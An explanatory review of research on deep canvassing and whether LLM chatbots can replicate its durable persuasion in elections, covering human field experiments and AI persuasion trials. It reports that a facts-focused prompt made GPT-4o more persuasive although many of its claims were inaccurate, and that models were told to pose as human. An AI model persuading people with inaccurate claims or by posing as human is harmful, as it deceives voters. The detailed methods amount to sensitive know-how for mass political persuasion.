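# Can conversational AI reproduce deep canvassing's durable persuasion at campaign scale?

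## What deep canvassing is and what its field experiments found

Deep canvassing is a method of political persuasion in which a canvasser and a voter talk for about ten minutes, usually at the voter's front door, and exchange personal stories about an issue or a group of people. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks and listens without condemning the answer. Ordinary canvassing, a quick pitch for a candidate or a ballot measure, moves very few votes in general elections, but in randomized field experiments deep canvassing has reduced prejudice for months. It is slow, because an organization has to recruit and train the canvassers, and each canvasser can talk to only one voter at a time.

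Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can hold thousands of conversations at once, so they might be able to do the canvasser's job. Some people expect this to make lasting persuasion cheap, because the need for trained labor limited the method. Others think the main limit is voters' attention, and that AI does little to increase it. Judging between these views requires knowing whether AI conversations have lasting effects, whether those effects survive in a contested election, and whether campaigns can get voters to start talking. These questions all depend on what human canvassers achieve and why, which is less settled than the method's reputation suggests.

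### Where the method came from

The method comes from the Leadership Lab at the Los Angeles LGBT Center. In 2008 staff there decided to talk to people who had voted against same-sex marriage to understand them better. Activists in Minnesota adapted the conversations for phone banks during the state's 2012 marriage campaign. The Center's staff later asked academics to test whether the approach worked.

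The first published study of whether deep canvassing works was based on fake data. In December 2014, *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in which conversations with gay canvassers appeared to shift views on same-sex marriage for nine months. *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016) recounts that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found irregularities in the data while conducting their own study of the Center's canvassing. *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015, after they and Peter Aronow presented evidence that LaCour had invented the data.

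Their own study went ahead in South Florida, which offered an unusual opportunity, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*. In December 2014, the Miami-Dade County Commission had passed an ordinance protecting transgender people from discrimination in housing, employment and public accommodations. Volunteers and staff from the Center and SAVE, a local LGBT organization, feared a backlash and went door to door to try to prevent it.

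### A conversation, step by step

In the visits described in *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), canvassers knocked unannounced, asked for the voter on their list and introduced themselves as volunteers from SAVE. They told the voter that a public vote on repealing the ordinance might be coming, and asked what the voter thought and why. Then they showed a video with arguments on both sides. At this point they also explained what "transgender" means, and transgender canvassers mentioned that they were transgender.

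Next, canvassers talked about transgender people's experiences and asked the voter to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They then encouraged the voter to use that memory to understand what transgender people go through, a step psychologists call analogic perspective-taking. At the end, they asked whether and how the conversation had changed the voter's mind, so that the voter would put any change into their own words.

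*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) explains why deep canvassing should work when argument so often fails, starting from the idea that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Giving way means admitting an error, and it can feel like being manipulated. A claim such as "immigrants are only a small share of the population" also invites a direct rebuttal ("but they will still compete for our jobs"), whereas a story is hard to rebut and tends to absorb people. A listener who passes no judgment should lower the threat further. Kalla and Broockman call this combination the non-judgmental exchange of narratives. Under their definition, the persuader can tell a relevant personal story or draw one out of the other person, but must listen to that person's views without judging them.

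### How the experiments measure an effect

Broockman and Kalla began the Miami experiment by mailing 68,378 registered voters an invitation to an online survey that didn't mention canvassing, and 1,825 people took it. They then split these people at random, by household. Canvassers would visit 913 of them to talk about transgender people and the other 912 to talk about recycling.

The recycling visit is a placebo conversation. Most people do not come to the door, and those who do probably differ from those who don't. They may be older, friendlier, or home more often. Comparing the people who talked to a canvasser with everyone who had no visit would confuse the effect of the conversation with the effect of these differences. Because canvassers knocked on both groups' doors in the same way, Broockman and Kalla could compare the people who answered in each group. In all, 501 people came to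 the door, including the recycling group, so only about half of them heard anything about transgender people.

A placebo also makes the experiment much more sensitive. Without one, researchers can make a valid comparison only between everyone assigned to a visit and everyone assigned to none, whether or not they opened the door. If a fraction *c* of people open it, the measurable effect shrinks to *c* times its true size, and the researchers need 1/*c* times as many survey respondents to detect it equally well. In Miami *c* was 501/1,825, or about 0.27, so they would have needed roughly 3.6 times as many.

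The researchers emailed follow-up surveys starting three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the visits. They presented these as further rounds of the same general opinion survey from a university, and put the few questions about transgender people among dozens on other subjects. Respondents who connected the survey with the canvasser might have given the answers they thought the canvasser wanted, but Broockman and Kalla looked for signs that respondents suspected a connection and found none.

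The design measures the effect on people who joined a survey and then answered the door, less than one percent of the voters invited. Most of the rest ignored the survey invitation, so the figure is a poor guide to how many voters would answer the door to a campaign. But it does mean that the results come from unusually cooperative voters.

### The Miami results

Fifty-six canvassers took part, 15 of them transgender. The conversation raised ratings of transgender people by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward a group. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The group that had talked about transgender people also scored higher than the placebo group on a broader index of acceptance in all four follow-ups, including the one at three months, which 385 people completed.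 Both Democrats and Republicans became more accepting, and both transgender and nontransgender canvassers were effective.

The evidence on support for the law itself is weaker. Broockman and Kalla measured support for the ordinance on a scale from –3 to +3 and found no difference between the groups at three days or three weeks. They suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", registered that suspicion before the next survey, and added a definition to the question. In that survey, at six weeks, the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive. The researchers then showed everyone one of three real attack ads from campaigns elsewhere and asked again. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, at 0.40 points. By three months the effect of the ads had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points.

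This is good evidence that the attitude change could withstand an opposing ad, though one ad in a survey is a much weaker test than a campaign that runs such ads for weeks. The estimates after the ad and at three months are also only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction. Both would narrowly miss the conventional threshold on the more usual two-tailed test.

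Deep canvassing is interesting because of its persistence, the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure at a later date, but the Miami data provide only a rough estimate of it. The effect on acceptance of transgender people clearly remained at three months. But the sample and the weighting of the index changed slightly between surveys, so Broockman and Kalla warn against comparing the estimates too closely. For the law, five sixths of the six-week effect remained at three months. But each of those two estimates has a standard error of around 0.16 scale points, so the data are about as consistent with no decay as with the loss of half the effect.

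The study was well received, partly because there were few others like it. A political scientist writing on the blog The Monkey Cage quoted a review by the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck, which counted hundreds of recent studies on reducing prejudice and found that only about 11 percent tested a causal effect in the real world. The political scientist also cautioned that the choice of topic may have made persuasion easier. Transgender rights were new to many voters in 2015 and opinion was already changing fast, so the canvassers may have reached people who were about to change their minds anyway. The results might differ for abortion, where aggregate opinion has barely moved in decades.

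### Three more experiments, and smaller effects

Kalla and Broockman's 2020 paper partly addresses that doubt, because its first experiment concerned unauthorized immigrants, about whom most Americans already had views. Across three experiments in seven US locations, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. Many of the canvassers and their organizations had little or no experience with the method.

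The first experiment is the most informative because it isolated the effect of exchanging narratives without judgment. Some voters had a conversation that used only arguments, while others had the same conversation with the exchange added. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or on views about immigration policy. The conversation that included the exchange reduced what Kalla and Broockman call exclusionary attitudes (prejudice against a group, and opposition to policies that would help it) for at least four months. The null result is also evidence against the worry that voters changed their survey answers only out of politeness, because a courteous canvasser visited both groups.

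The effect was *d* = 0.08, where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. This lets researchers compare results across scales. An effect of 0.08 would move a person from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 53rd. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would amount to 2 points.

The second and third experiments were again about transgender people. Kalla and Broockman tried versions of deep canvassing that would be easier to spread. In one version of the second experiment, canvassers shared only other people's stories, using video. In the third, canvassers had the whole conversation by phone. Prejudice fell by 0.08 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.04 in the third.

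These effects are considerably smaller than Miami's. The standard deviation of a 0-to-100 scale cannot exceed 50, so Miami's 10 thermometer points equal at least 0.2 standard deviations, and more on any realistic spread of answers. Part of the gap may arise because the Miami estimates cover people who had the conversation, and an average that included people who opened the door but declined to talk would be lower. The topic may also matter. Sample size probably explains some of the gap. With around 400 people at each follow-up, Miami's margin of error was wide enough that an effect of 0.08 would most likely have gone undetected, and small studies that do detect an effect tend to overestimate it. The 2020 figures are probably the better benchmark for whether a machine can match deep canvassing.

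### Which ingredient does the work

In 2016 Broockman and Kalla attributed the effect to perspective-taking and its duration to active processing, meaning that voters had to think hard during the conversation. They acknowledged that they had tested neither idea. By 2020 they had changed their minds about perspective-taking. The Miami conversations had contained a lot else, including plain information about who transgender people are. The video version also worked without asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own, so recalling one could not be essential.

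The 2020 immigration experiment added stories and non-judgmental listening together, so either one could have produced the whole effect.

In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) used field and survey experiments to separate three narrative strategies, including analogic perspective-taking, that earlier canvassers had always combined. Their evidence favored perspective-getting, in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the other group and doesn't have to contribute a story. *When hearts meet minds* (2025), a paper on attitudes to refugees, describes the purpose of perspective-getting as exposing people to what an individual member of the other group has lived through and felt.

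The best evidence on listening comes from *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat, 2025). Trained professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practiced high-quality, non-judgmental listening. They could therefore measure the effect of each, both immediately after the conversation and five weeks later.

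The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change was still there at five weeks. As its advocates expect, listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but it made the story no more persuasive. In Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, Porat said that listening may play a smaller part in changing minds than people had assumed.

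This result is awkward for the theory behind the method, especially the active-processing account, because participants processed more but were not persuaded more. However, it comes from one topic and one format, and it compares better listening with less attentive listening, not with scolding. Santoro and colleagues also used assigned exposure, meaning they recruited people and placed them in a conversation. On a doorstep, a voter can shut the door after thirty seconds, and good listening may keep them talking. That benefit would matter to a campaign, but it is hard to detect when participants have already agreed to talk.

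These findings are mostly encouraging for the use of LLMs. An LLM has no life experience, so it cannot honestly tell a voter about a time someone judged it. But canvassers didn't need to belong to the group they were talking about, either in Miami or in the 2020 experiments. Stories from third parties worked on video, and phone conversations had some effect even though voters couldn't see the canvasser. People would most doubt whether a chatbot is really listening to them, but listening added nothing measurable to persuasion. On this evidence, an LLM would need a true story about a real person and the ability to tell it well.

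A person relayed the story in every one of these experiments, so the results don't show how much of the effect depends on having a person do it. Someone who gives up an afternoon to tell strangers about an immigrant shows that they care about that immigrant, and it seems quite possible that voters respond to this as much as to the story.

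## The case that AI can reproduce the effect, and the trials so far

Optimists argue that deep canvassing works because of what the canvasser says, and that an LLM can say the same things. Canvassers already follow a script, and an LLM can follow one as closely in its ten-thousandth conversation as in its first. It also stays polite when insulted. Once a campaign has written the instructions, each additional conversation costs little beyond computing time.

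According to *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), if a chatbot achieves only a fraction of the effect of a doorstep visit, a campaign can make up the difference by reaching more people. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument about budgets, saying that cheap chatbots could give poorer campaigns a kind of personal contact with voters that used to require a large staff. Some of the tools already exist. In July 2026, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* described bots that imitate candidates and text with thousands of voters at once.

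### The closest test

The most direct test of the idea is *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues. In 2024 they had 1,108 US adults talk with an LLM, randomly assigning them to either a deep-canvassing conversation about undocumented immigration or a placebo conversation with the same structure about smartphone preferences.

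Right after the conversation, the immigration group scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on prejudice and 0.14 higher on support for pro-immigration policies. Five weeks later, during the 2024 presidential election, its prejudice score was still 2.56 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale (*p* = 0.005). If the standard deviation was around 25 points, that is about 0.10 standard deviations, which would mean most of the initial reduction in prejudice remained.

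Costello and colleagues gave a less favorable account in the previous version of the preprint, *Deep canvassing using AI*. They reported that the effects on both prejudice and policy support had shrunk to 30 to 40 percent of their initial size by five weeks. The newer version's abstract gives the 2.56-point figure for prejudice but doesn't mention policy support at five weeks.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. If 2.56 points was 40 percent of the immediate effect, the immediate effect was 6.4 points. That would equal 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 50 points, which would require half the participants to answer 0 and the other half to answer 100. Costello and colleagues probably measured or modeled the five-week outcome differently in the two versions. Some of the reduction in prejudice seems to have lasted five weeks, but it could be anywhere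 from a third to nearly all of it. The effect on policy support is less certain.

Costello and colleagues also used an LLM to code the transcripts and look for predictors of a change of mind. The best predictor, for both prejudice and policy support, was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the model then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges didn't predict change. This pattern fits the human evidence for perspective-getting, but it is weaker evidence because nobody assigned the sequence at random. People who readily admit that they have no experience of immigration may hold their views less firmly, and they might have changed their minds whatever the model said next.

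### Two trials on transgender prejudice

Offer-Westort and colleagues tested the most literal version of the claim that the script produces the effect. Their social media agent detects what the person is talking about and sends a relevant message that the researchers wrote in advance, either information or a story about someone else's experience. They based these messages on the scripts that allies of transgender people had used in the original canvassing study.

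The estimated effects were positive and significant after statistical adjustment. But people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates, which can create a difference between the groups even if the conversation did nothing. Offer-Westort and colleagues therefore also calculated the range of effects possible under extreme assumptions about the people who dropped out, and that range includes zero.

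Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, had the same trouble with an LLM. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to either about six exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o or no conversation. Their prompt followed the general course of deep canvassing by instructing the model to draw out the person's values, affirm them, and build understanding through common ground or simulated personal stories. The model was then supposed to argue for transgender rights in terms of the moral values the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire. The treatment therefore mixed deep canvassing with tailored argument. The tailoring was limited in practice, since the model emphasized fairness most in roughly nine out of ten chats.

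Immediately afterwards, participants who had talked to the model rated transgender people 4 to 5 points higher on the feeling thermometer. They also agreed somewhat more with statements supporting transgender rights and were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition. A week later, in the researchers' most thoroughly adjusted estimates, the effect on the thermometer had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04. Neither of the week-later effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

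Crabtree and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence the effects lasted even a week. That is a fair reading of the results for the thermometer and the willingness to act, but the estimate for agreement with the statements hardly changed, from 0.088 to 0.087. It stopped being significant because fewer than half of the participants came back, which made the estimate much less precise. It is therefore unclear from this trial whether the effect on agreement lasted.

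Dropout also makes the immediate results less certain. About 12 percent of the people assigned to the chat dropped out before finishing the first survey, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. People who quit a conversation about transgender rights are probably less sympathetic than those who stay, so the remaining participants would look more accepting than the control group even if the model had no effect. The effects held up when Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial attitudes, but under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. A placebo chat, like the one about smartphones, would probably have made the dropout rates more similar.

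### A longer follow-up on a different subject

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) followed people for eighteen weeks. The study was about whether buying and selling kidneys should be legal, so it has no direct bearing on prejudice. Participants had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalization using utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. A control group instead wrote a paragraph about their own position.

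Eighteen weeks later, the people who had talked to the chatbot were still about 0.3 points more favorable on a nine-point scale than they had been at the start. Sheen takes this as evidence of lasting change, but the better test is whether they changed more than the control group did. The difference between the groups was 0.42 standard deviations right after the chat, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen, and the last two estimates are not statistically significant. Perhaps a third of the effect lasted, but the 350 people left by the end were too few to confirm it.

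Sheen also found that only the narrative arguments produced a significant change from the starting point at seven weeks. That result only just reached significance, and the pattern over time didn't differ significantly between the conditions. It is therefore weak evidence that stories outlast other arguments, which would matter for deep canvassing.

### Evidence that the method adds little

So far these trials compare AI deep canvassing with a neutral chat or with nothing, so they don't show that it works better than other ways an LLM might persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared deep canvassing with other approaches in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts.

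With a basic prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as possible, the conversation moved people 8.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. A prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. The deep canvassing prompt did significantly worse than the basic one. Across the prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The facts-and-evidence prompt made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive even though only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts.

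This result is weaker evidence against deep canvassing than it looks, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only part of the method under that name. Their prompt told the model to draw out the user's views and listen thoroughly before giving arguments, and they tested storytelling with a separate prompt. In human deep canvassing, the stories seem to matter more than the listening. Conversations were also limited to ten turns, so a model that spent several turns listening had fewer left for persuasion.

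Hackenburg and colleagues also measured a different outcome from the one deep canvassing is designed to change. They asked people for their opinion on a policy minutes after the conversation. Many of the policies concerned subjects such as transport or taxes, where people may lack information and there may be no disliked group to feel differently about. In the 2020 canvassing experiment on immigration, by contrast, arguments alone had no detectable effect.

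Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to argue with Americans about immigration and about teachers' political views in the classroom. The AI moved participants' policy views toward those of their opponents, but it had weaker and inconsistent effects on whether they saw opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect. Prompts can also rank differently depending on the outcome measured. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior.

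The difference in outcomes can't explain everything, because the story sequences in Costello and colleagues' transcripts predicted changes in policy support as well as prejudice. Settling the matter would require a trial that randomly assigns an LLM to tell a story or give facts and measures prejudice weeks later.

The durability that deep canvassing is known for may be less unusual than it seems. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the conversations. This was the average across a mixture of prompts, most of them unrelated to deep canvassing. It is about the same as the 30 to 40 percent that Costello and colleagues first reported at five weeks.

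### Whether the conversation itself matters

A campaign wouldn't need a chatbot if a written message worked as well as a conversation. Argyle and colleagues compared four approaches: a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn argument, and a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. The interview is the most similar to a deep canvasser's questioning. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither form of conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

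Hackenburg and colleagues got a different result in 2025. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. The two findings may not conflict, because Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a written message moves people by about 3 points, a conversation that is 50 percent better adds only 1.5, which they could easily have missed. Hackenburg's larger study is more convincing on this point, and it implies that conversation helps but a good written message achieves about two thirds of the effect.

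### Machines against people

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) directly compared an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a human storyteller. The researchers wrote the prompts using training materials from the human canvassing experiments. Claude tried to persuade people that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who had excelled at school but couldn't afford college because of their immigration status.

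The chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video raised it by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The researchers also told the model to present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and this made no difference at either point. That is some evidence that people don't need to believe they are talking to a person to be persuaded, although a chatbot's written claim to be human is a much weaker sign that someone cares than a volunteer at the door.

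The comparison also weakens the case for chatbots, because a video needs no conversation. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues replaced the teacher with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The ads did as well as a newer chatbot on the share of people who supported the policy, and slightly better on the five-point scale.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents in live text chats about UK policies. They paid 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm £140 an hour. Half of the canvassers had held roughly 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the AI moved people 5.9 points more than that. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions,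 moved people 8.3 points, which was 4.6 fewer than the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

The AI outperformed the coached debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared.

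This matters for deep canvassing because the conversations are spoken, at the door or on the phone. A person can talk several times faster than those debaters typed, and a voter can't listen to 294 words in a second. An AI caller would probably do about as well as a skilled human caller, but no better. The case for AI doesn't require it to do better, because it would still be much cheaper.

The canvassers in this contest were fundraisers who discussed policy in typed conversations, so it didn't test deep canvassing. But in 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the outcome was again opinion on policy.

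### Human and AI effects after the same delay

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the 2026 contest that September, five to ten months after their conversations. Most of the effect had disappeared for both kinds of persuader. The table compares these results with those of the other trials that report figures at two points in time.

| Trial | Persuader | Outcome | Right after | Later | Delay |
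|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | AI | Prejudice against undocumented immigrants | 0.12 standard deviations | 2.56 points out of 100 | 5 weeks |
| Crabtree and colleagues | AI | Warmth toward transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points, not significant | 1 week |
| Chen and colleagues | AI | Immigration policy (1–5) | 0.36 points | 0.21 points | 5 weeks |
| Chen and colleagues | Human, on video | Immigration policy (1–5) | 0.35 points | 0.20 points | 5 weeks |
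| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | AI | UK policies (0–100) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Humans, by text | UK policies (0–100) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5–10 months |

AI is at least as good as people at changing policy opinions. Its effect matched that of the human video at five weeks, and in the 2026 contest it was still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders months later.

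Nobody has run the same comparison for prejudice. Costello and colleagues found an effect of around 0.10 standard deviations at five weeks, similar to the 0.08 that human canvassers achieved in 2020. But the human effect lasted at least four months, and neither of the two LLM trials on prejudice followed people for longer than five weeks. The steep decline in the 2026 contest is a reason to doubt that an AI effect would last that long, but not a strong one, because the human persuaders' effects on those policy questions disappeared too.

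## Whether conversation can move votes in a contested election

The trials so far measured prejudice or opinions on policy. Most campaigns want votes, usually for a candidate whose party voters already know, and those votes are much harder to change. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) argued that the best estimate of how much campaign contact affects Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. A year earlier, they had published the Miami results, which supported the idea that conversation can persuade.

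### The campaign ceiling

Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 experiments in which real campaigns contacted voters by mail, by phone, in person or through advertising. Contact in the last two months before a general election raised the favored candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from –0.29 to 0.55. On the best estimate, a campaign gains one vote for about every 800 people it contacts, or one for every 175 on the most optimistic reading.

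Few of those experiments measured the effect of personal contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies with Working America, a national canvassing organization. Most used placebo visits and separate opinion surveys, as in Miami. With the new studies included, personal contact close to a general election raised vote share by an estimated 0.58 points, and the interval (–0.50 to 1.66) still included zero. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on it. This is ordinary canvassing, so the results don't show whether deep canvassing would do better.

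Extra persuasion in a general election has very little effect on vote choice, a limit called the campaign ceiling here. Campaigns as a whole may still matter, because most of the experiments measured the effect of one more contact on voters who were also seeing the rest of the campaign, and many effects too small to detect could add up. Candidates may also win or lose votes by changing their positions, which these experiments didn't test.

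Contact did better in ballot measure campaigns, where the average effect was 3.23 percentage points, with an interval well above zero. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.51 points, but its interval ran from –1.40 to 10.42. The best evidence that persuasion works in primaries comes from Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral race, where Working America's canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points.

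Contact long before a general election also seems to persuade voters, but the effect doesn't last. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but that gain had disappeared by election day. When canvassers repeated the program closer to the election, it had no detectable effect, even at first.

A campaign can occasionally exceed the ceiling by working unusually hard to find persuadable voters. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who shared its position, many of whom didn't realize that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them. The mail reduced his support among these voters by about 4 points. In 2016, Working America used its early experiments to find responsive voters and then concentrated on them. In a brief on the research, Kalla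 and Broockman (2017) reported that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have. This evidence is weaker because it compares trends among voters who were not randomly assigned. Across the four estimates of this kind for presidential and Senate races, the average effect was about 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

### Whether a better conversation would raise the ceiling

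Party loyalty is the most obvious explanation for the ceiling. Most Americans now agree with their own party on the issues they have opinions about, so a campaign can tell them little that would make them switch. This would explain why persuasion works better in primaries and ballot measures, which can be just as competitive but have no party label to guide voters.

If party loyalty makes people defensive, a nonjudgmental conversation might help, although better listening didn't make conversations more persuasive in Santoro and colleagues' experiment. But loyalty may also be a reasonable shortcut. A voter who knows a candidate is a Democrat already knows a lot about what the candidate will do, and a friendlier conversation wouldn't change that.

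Even voters who disagree with their party's candidate may return to the party. Endres and Panagopoulos studied voters in Kentucky's 2015 election for governor who disagreed with their party's candidate about the state's health insurance exchange. Telling these voters where the candidates stood made them more likely to say they would defect, but they did not necessarily do so when they voted.

Another explanation is that voters have already heard the arguments. By the last weeks of a campaign, the media have repeated most of what a canvasser could say, and voters have remembered as much of it as they want to. Broockman and Kalla tested this explanation against party loyalty in survey experiments with nearly 100,000 people during the 2020 presidential race. Kalla described the results in an interview, *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann 2022). Voters knew less about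 Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, and messages about Biden, positive or negative, moved the vote margin by about 4 points. Messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 4 points means about two people in 100 switched.

Specific claims also worked better than vague ones, and pro-Biden messages moved strong Republicans about as much as weak ones. Party loyalty alone would predict neither result. But right after reading a message, participants reported only how they intended to vote, and Kalla warned against expecting effects of this size in a real campaign.

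If missing information is the constraint, an AI could help by finding out in conversation what a particular voter doesn't know. The benefit should be greatest in races that voters know little about. In Kalla and Broockman's 2016 experiment in North Carolina, canvassers talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no detectable effect on either. On the same visits they left leaflets about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, and support for the endorsed candidate rose by about 9 points. Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey. The race also lacked both party labels and publicity, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Still, the leaflet's effect in an obscure race, and the lack of a detectable effect from conversation in two famous ones, suggests that the race matters more than the quality of the contact.

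Kalla and Broockman's null results can't be explained by opposing messages canceling out, another common explanation for why campaigns have little effect. They compared individual voters randomly assigned to two groups, and a rival campaign couldn't have known whom to answer. Its messages would have reached both groups and left the difference between them intact, as the attack ad did in the Miami study. Hearing both sides may make voters harder to move with one more message, but that is a version of the claim that they have already heard the arguments.

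Deep canvassing's successes have come where these constraints are weak. Miami's ordinance had no party label, and its subject was new to many voters. Costello and colleagues found reduced prejudice during the 2024 presidential election, but someone can feel warmer toward immigrants and still vote for the same candidate. Deep canvassing's record therefore gives some reason to expect results in ballot measure campaigns, but much less in races between well-known candidates.

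### AI conversations about real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change support for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, then had a short chat with a model randomly assigned to support one of them. The table shows the gap afterwards between people who talked to one candidate's model and people who talked to the other's. The Canadian and Polish results are for the standard prompt, and the Polish votes are for the first round.

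| Election | Gap in preference (scale points) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps combine the effects of both models, so a single campaign's model would have a smaller effect, perhaps around half as large. In the US experiment, people who initially opposed the model's candidate moved more. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her when it talked about policy. About 34 percent of the US effect remained some 41 days later, which would leave a gap of roughly one scale point.

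The fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelics. Strong opponents who talked to a model that favored legalization ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group. Among people without extreme views, support differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to a model in favor and those who talked to a model against. The groups were small (99 and 193 people), but the contrast with the presidential race is consistent with the campaign ceiling.

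It is less clear why the effects in Canada and Poland were more than three times as large as the American one. Voters there may have known less about the candidates or had weaker party loyalties, but Lin and colleagues didn't design the experiments to test either explanation.

Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that deep canvassing may be the wrong method for candidates. When they told the model not to use facts or evidence, its effect on preference fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. They didn't test exchanging personal stories, so that might still work, but the conversations that moved people relied heavily on information.

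### From a scale to a vote

An average shift on a preference scale doesn't show how many votes changed. If everyone moves 2.9 points toward Harris, only people who were already within 2.9 points of the midpoint, 50, change sides. The same average could come from 3 percent of people moving all the way from Trump to Harris while nobody else moves. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), as the manuscript was then called, made this point and asked for an analysis of people who had crossed 50, because a move from 100 to 98 is almost no concession.

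The stated votes in the table partly answer this objection, since they shifted about as much as the scale ratings did. But some of that shift probably came from a candidate's own supporters becoming more inclined to vote. After talking to the model that argued for their candidate, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher than before, and Harris supporters 2.4 points higher. Lin and colleagues suggest that the changes in stated votes combine this mobilization with persuasion of opponents.

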